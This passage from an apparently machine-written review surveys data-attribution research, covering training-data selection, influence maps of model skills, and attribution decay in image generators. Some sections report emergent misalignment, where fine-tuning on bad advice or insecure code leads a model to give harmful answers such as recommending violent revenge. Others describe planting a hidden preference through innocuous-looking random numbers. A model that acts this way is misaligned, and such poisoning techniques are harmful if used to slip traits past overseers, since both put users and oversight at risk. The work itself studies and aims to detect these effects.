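RDS+ also did well on GSM8K in Heo and colleagues' tests, so selecting data similar to the target is not harmful in itself. Top-k selection must have failed in Su and colleagues' experiment for a more specific reason. One possible reason is that it tended to select short prompts, since random selection with similar prompt lengths also did worse on average than ordinary random selection.

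With gradient scores fixed, changing the selection rule made a clear difference. The maximum rule, which LESS uses, did poorly on three of the five tasks. Round-robin had an advantage only at small budgets, and two rules based on optimal transport did better at larger ones. These rules match the selected examples to the queries as a whole, and one of them gives near-duplicates less weight.

None of these results carried over reliably to another pool, Dolci Instruct, where the two text-based measures matched or beat gradients. In some settings, even the best selection did not improve on the model before fine-tuning. A result from one pool and one model therefore doesn't reliably predict what will work elsewhere.

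### Selection during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes influence harder to compute, because the training data include the model's own attempts. For each problem, the model writes several solutions and gets a reward for those with the correct final answer. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, timed one training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Writing the solutions took 320 seconds, and computing the gradients and updating the model took 36.

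The CROPI method scores problems using solutions that the model generated before training, so it doesn't need new ones for scoring. It adjusts for how likely the current model would be to generate those solutions. A problem's score is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient of a set of validation problems. If there are several validation sets, CROPI ranks the problems for each set and adds up the reciprocals of the ranks, so first place counts 1 and tenth place 0.1. It then trains the model on the top 10% of problems for a while, rescores the whole pool and selects again.

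The targets were GSM8K and the harder MATH. After 1,000 steps, the model averaged 70.3% on the two with CROPI and 69.4% with ordinary training on the full data set. CROPI had already reached 69.5% after 500 steps. Zhu and colleagues report that it needed 2.66 times fewer steps overall, but this does not include the time spent on scoring. Selecting problems by how often the model solved them gave 69.3%, and another influence-based baseline gave 68.7%.

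CROPI supports using influence scores to choose data during training, but it has no group term. It selects again at each stage, so its choices adapt as the model trains, much as greedy removal recomputes its scores after each refit. Within a stage, however, near-copies of a high-scoring problem all score highly.

### The results side by side

The last column of this table says whether a study compared a selection method with the same method minus its group term.

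| Study | Budget | Random | Single-point influence | Group-aware or varied selection | Isolates the group term? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heo and colleagues, average of seven tasks | 5% of about 270,000 examples | 63.00 | 57.31 (additive), 61.17 (LESS) | 66.85 | yes, together with the self terms |
| Yu and colleagues, 412M parameters | 32.8 billion tokens | 0.214 | 0.223 (MATES), 0.227 (no relationship weights) | 0.235 | yes |
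| Yu and colleagues, 1.4B parameters | 28 billion tokens | 0.295 | 0.303 (MATES) | 0.307 | no |
| Su and colleagues, GSM8K | 1,000 of 10,000 examples | 0.389 | 0.263 | 0.553 (quotas) | no, it isolates the quotas |
| Nayak and colleagues, five tasks | 500 to 10,000 examples | often competitive at large budgets | LESS's rule weak on three tasks | round-robin best at small budgets | no, it isolates the selection rule |
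| Zhu and colleagues, GSM8K and MATH | 10% of the problems per stage | full data: 69.4 | 70.3 | none | no |

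## What has group influence shown about the behaviour of trained models?

Researchers also use influence scores to trace a trained model's skills or faults to parts of its training data. To test such an explanation, they have to retrain the model without that data and check whether the behaviour weakens more than it does when they remove the same amount at random. These tests have supported influence scores for some small fine-tuning datasets, but the results for pretraining data are mixed.

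### A map of where four skills come from

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo3-7B, a language model that Ai2 released together with its training data. They chose four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science, and the social science and STEM parts of MMLU test knowledge.

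They considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them over groups. A classifier sorted the documents by 24 topics, such as literature, and 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forums, which gives 576 bins. For a bin with documents $D_k$ and a benchmark with questions $Q$, the bin's score is

$$\bar s_k=\frac1{|D_k|}\sum_{j\in D_k}\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}s(j,q)$$

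where $s(j,q)$ is the influence score of document $j$ on question $q$. This groups both training examples and test predictions.

Matlin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents per bin, for a total of 5.68 million out of about 1.26 billion. If the errors in the document scores are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the random error 100 times smaller. Averaging does not reduce errors that all documents in a bin share.

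The average measures how useful a typical document in a bin is, not how much the whole bin contributed. A small bin with a high average may have contributed less than a huge bin with a low average.

SocialIQA differed most from the other benchmarks. Its highest-scoring formats were customer support, FAQs and question-and-answer forums, while technical documentation scored highest for the other three. Across the bins, its scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other benchmark, compared with at least 0.53 among the other three.

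Much of this difference may come from one odd bin, customer-support pages about literature. After Matlin and colleagues rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this bin scored $+16.0$ for SocialIQA and $-7.3$ for MMLU's social science questions. It accounts for about 44% of the variance in the SocialIQA scores ($16^2/576$) and contributes about $-0.2$ to the correlation between the two benchmarks. Matlin and colleagues note that averages over whole topics and formats show the same contrast, but this bin alone adds about 0.67 to SocialIQA's averages for both literature and customer support.

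#### What happened when the model unlearned the documents

Retraining a model of this size without each group would take too much compute. Matlin and colleagues instead used *machine unlearning*, which is further training meant to make a model forget chosen documents while keeping its other abilities. For each topic, they applied it to the documents with the most influence on a benchmark and, separately, to random documents from the same topic as a baseline.

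On SocialIQA, forgetting the influential documents lowered accuracy clearly more than forgetting random ones ($p\approx10^{-5}$). For the STEM questions, the difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. For the social science questions, the difference was not significant. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting influential documents typically lowered accuracy slightly less than forgetting random ones. The Georgia Tech project page describes the result as partial causal validation.

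Both sets of documents come from the same topic, so this comparison tests whether the scores can pick out important documents within a topic. It does not test the map's comparisons between topics, such as whether literature matters more than software documentation for social reasoning. Unlearning also differs from retraining, since a model made to unlearn a document may not behave like one trained without it.

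### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that researchers can remove some of the data and retrain the model. Several studies have done this to examine *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

An influence function normally starts from one answer to one query, and the training examples with the highest scores often just share words with that answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a trait instead. When a model reads a text $x$, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called *activations*, $a(x)$. Researchers can find a direction $v$ in which the activations tend to move when a text shows a trait such as "evil". The new target function is the activation in that direction,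 $f_v=v^\top a(x)$, and the influence of training example $z$ is

$$\nabla f_v^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

with the gradients taken with respect to the model's parameters, as before. The calculation still needs some text $x$, so Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own answers that showed the trait most strongly.

The experiment used four datasets, containing extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. The examples were ranked, some were removed, and Qwen2.5-7B was retrained. Another language model then rated how evil the retrained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

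Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the rating on every dataset, and concept influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top-scoring 10–20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a rating of about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected examples.

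The paper compares removing the highest-scoring examples with removing the lowest-scoring ones, but doesn't describe removing examples at random. Half of the data was harmless, so a method could do well just by telling bad examples from harmless ones. The results therefore don't show how well the scores rank the bad examples among themselves.

#### Groups that share a feature

Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential examples with a *sparse autoencoder* to see what the examples had in common. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set. Many features respond to a recognizable subject, such as crime or cooking. The training examples that activate a feature form a group, and the group's score is the sum of their influences. An example can belong to several groups.

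One of the fine-tuned model's answers recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while concept influence traced it to groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

They then removed whole groups from the opinions dataset, starting with the most influential, and retrained the model. Choosing the groups by concept influence again changed the evil rating more than choosing them by ordinary influence. The difference was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

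A final test used a real collection of conversations with an assistant. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that a simple filter rated safest also gave a score of 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. The filter measures each example's activation along the direction $v$ and uses no gradients, which makes it about 20 times faster. A comparison with a random 5% would show how much of the reduction in the evil rating came from choosing safe conversations rather than training on fewer.

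### Bad advice against a random baseline

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, made the missing comparison. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no harmless examples, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to 44 questions. To allow for randomness between training runs, they trained 12 models for each filtered dataset. These are the approximate results:

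| Removed from the training data | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 45% |
| random 20% | 45% |
| most influential 20% | 40% |
| least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by a safety classifier | no significant change |
| 20% rated least harmful by that classifier | 47% |

Removing examples at random had almost no effect, so the changes in the third and fourth rows come from the choice of examples. All the examples were bad advice, so the scores must reflect more than whether the advice was good or bad.

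Paulo and colleagues also split the ranked examples into tenths and trained a model on each tenth alone. Compared with a random tenth, the least influential tenth lowered the rate of misaligned answers by about 20 percentage points and the most influential tenth raised it by about 20. The rate mostly rose with influence across the whole ranking, so the scores were informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones. Some of this may reflect how well each model learned to give bad career advice, since training on the least influential examples also made models less likely to give it.

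Removing the most influential fifth of the examples had a much smaller effect than training only on influential examples, probably because the model still learns the behaviour from the remaining four fifths. So a small part of the data can be enough to make a model misaligned without being necessary for it.

The influence scores depend on the model as well as the data. For car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered one model's training data with another model's scores, the effect was generally smaller than with the model's own scores. They could not identify what makes an example influential. Advice that was clearly wrong or overconfident tended to score higher, but selecting examples for these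 qualities changed the model less than selecting them by influence.

### A favourite animal from random numbers

In the bad-advice experiments, each example at least has an obvious connection to harmful behaviour. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used data with no such connection. Their experiment builds on subliminal learning, which Anthropic illustrates with a "teacher" model that loves owls. A second model trained on the teacher's lists of numbers also comes to prefer owls. Long and Paulo used no teacher, only random numbers between 0 and 999:

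1. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 19,990 replies made up of random numbers.
2. They estimated how much training on each number pushed the model toward naming the elephant as its favourite animal instead of one of 16 others.
3. They returned to the original model and trained it on the same replies with some numbers *masked*. A masked number stays in the text, but the model is not trained to predict it.

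Before any of this training, the model named the elephant in 17% of its answers. These are the rates after training, averaged over five runs:

| Numbers masked | 10% masked | 27% masked | 50% masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| those pushing most strongly away from elephants | 50% | 80% | 92% |
| those pushing most strongly toward elephants | 1% | about 0% | about 0% |
| random | 18–21% | 18–21% | 18–21% |

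The same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but barely changed the rate for polar bears.

When Long and Paulo masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50%, passing the random baseline near the middle, so the effect did not depend on just a few numbers. Training on all the numbers left the elephant rate almost unchanged because the numbers that raised it and those that lowered it cancelled out. Masking numbers from only one of these groups removed that balance.

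Such small pushes can add up. Suppose 100,000 numbers have scores that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of a random 27% typically add up to about 140 above or below zero. The lowest 27% add up to about $-33{,}000$, more than 200 times as far from zero. The most extreme score is only about 4.4 from zero, so leaving any one number out of the masked set would make almost no difference.

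The numbers that work best differ between models, and even between runs of the same model with different seeds or data orders. Scores from the original model, before it had trained on any numbers, worked much less well, and masking by them raised the elephant rate only to about 25–28%. Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary and do not know why the method works.

### Influential examples without the expected property

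If training on random numbers can change a model's favourite animal, the most influential examples for a behaviour may not look relevant to it. Sindlinger and colleagues measured how often such examples do look relevant. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without every sentence their filters found containing a certain grammatical construction. One construction was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This confirmed that the model had relied on the sentences as a group.

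Sindlinger and colleagues then took test sentences that only the full model had judged correctly. They ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. They ran the same test for facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. The table gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the expected property, using the best of the three influence methods they tried. The figures are for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of general text and, in the last row, one trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia:

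| Property | Example | Share of the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "there" with a quantifier | There are few cars | 86% |
| words that need a negation, and word order in questions | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% |
| reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% |
| facts, general text collection | both names in one sentence | 35% |
| facts, Wikipedia | both names in one sentence | 26% |

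For reflexive pronouns, the share was much higher in models trained on less text. An ordinary keyword search found relevant sentences for these pronouns every time. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions but did worse than that method on the rest.

A model can still learn something useful from a sentence that lacks the expected property. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself", because both connect "boy" with a masculine pronoun. Of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences for facts, 66% named only one of the two things involved, such as Paris but not France, and 19% named both.

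Only another removal test can show whether such indirect evidence matters. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Sindlinger and colleagues report such a test for 15 grammatical constructions. They found that removing the most influential sentences their filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

Facts were much harder to remove than grammar. For each fact the Wikipedia model had learned, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both things the fact connects. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that name was very common. The model trained on the remaining text lost 261 of about 660 facts but gained about 160 others, so accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some gains came from removing a competing wrong answer. For example, without sentences about Warsaw, a model may be more likely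 to name Prague as the Czech capital.

### When removing one source changes nothing

Attribution research usually assumes that a small part of the training data is responsible for a behaviour, an assumption that *LMD3* (2024) calls the "data attribution hypothesis". In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) found that this assumption often fails for image generators, at least when the part is a single image, person or artist.

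Researchers studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. To find out what a model would have produced without a certain artist's work, they removed the artist's influence exactly instead of estimating it. They built each generator from several separately trained models and averaged their predictions. With twelve models, for example, each artist's work could be used to train a different combination of six, and there are 924 such combinations. Deleting an artist then means switching off the six models trained on that artist's work. Because no two artists have the same combination, every other artist's work was used to train at least one of the remaining models. The remaining models then generate an image from the same starting noise.

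For each generated image, Dai and Gifford measured the largest change that removing any one image, person or artist from the training data could cause. No attribution method could have found a single source with a larger effect, so this measurement needs no random baseline. They trained 24 generators on sets of 256 to 162,770 images and found that the largest change shrank as the training sets grew, which they call *attribution decay*.

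In one example, a generator was trained on 1,336 artworks, and the closest match to the generated image was a painting that may be by Robert Campin. Removing Campin's work changed the image markedly. With 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another image was by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the image largely unchanged. Dai and Gifford also checked whether influence declines as the training set grows by retraining 1,280 ordinary diffusion models, each without one handwritten digit. Removing a digit had less effect when the training set had 1,024 images than when it had 256.

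Removing a single training image has less effect as the dataset grows, but this could be only because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To rule this out, Dai and Gifford randomly divided handwritten digits into 96 groups and always removed one group, which kept the share constant. The effect still shrank as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. But random groups also become more alike as they grow. If the model were only estimating an average, making each group 32 times larger would reduce the effect of removing one by a factor of about 5.7, the square root of 32. The result therefore does not apply to groups whose members have something distinctive in common, such as all the images of the digit 7.

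Dai and Gifford suggest that attribution decays because large datasets contain the same useful information in many places. The ten duplicate points from earlier were a simple case, since no single copy was necessary but the group was. The random numbers were individually unimportant because each had a small effect of its own. Adding up their scores found sets with large effects, whereas adding up the duplicates' scores greatly underestimated their joint effect.

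If removing one source has almost no effect, the group it belongs to may still matter. Dai and Gifford say that their results do not rule out attribution to larger subsets. *GUDA* attempts this for groups such as an artistic style or a type of object, using unlearning to estimate what a generator would produce if it had not been trained on that group. Individual images can also be traced in rare cases, since even generators trained on about a billion images occasionally produce a near-copy of one.

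It can be difficult to decide which training examples belong in a group. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai whether a generator could still imitate David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* if all of Hockney's work were missing from its training data. Dai called the scenario speculative but said the generator could if traces of the painting remained in the data. Such traces would include parodies and photographs that happen to show the painting, so a test of Hockney's influence would have to remove those as well as his paintings.
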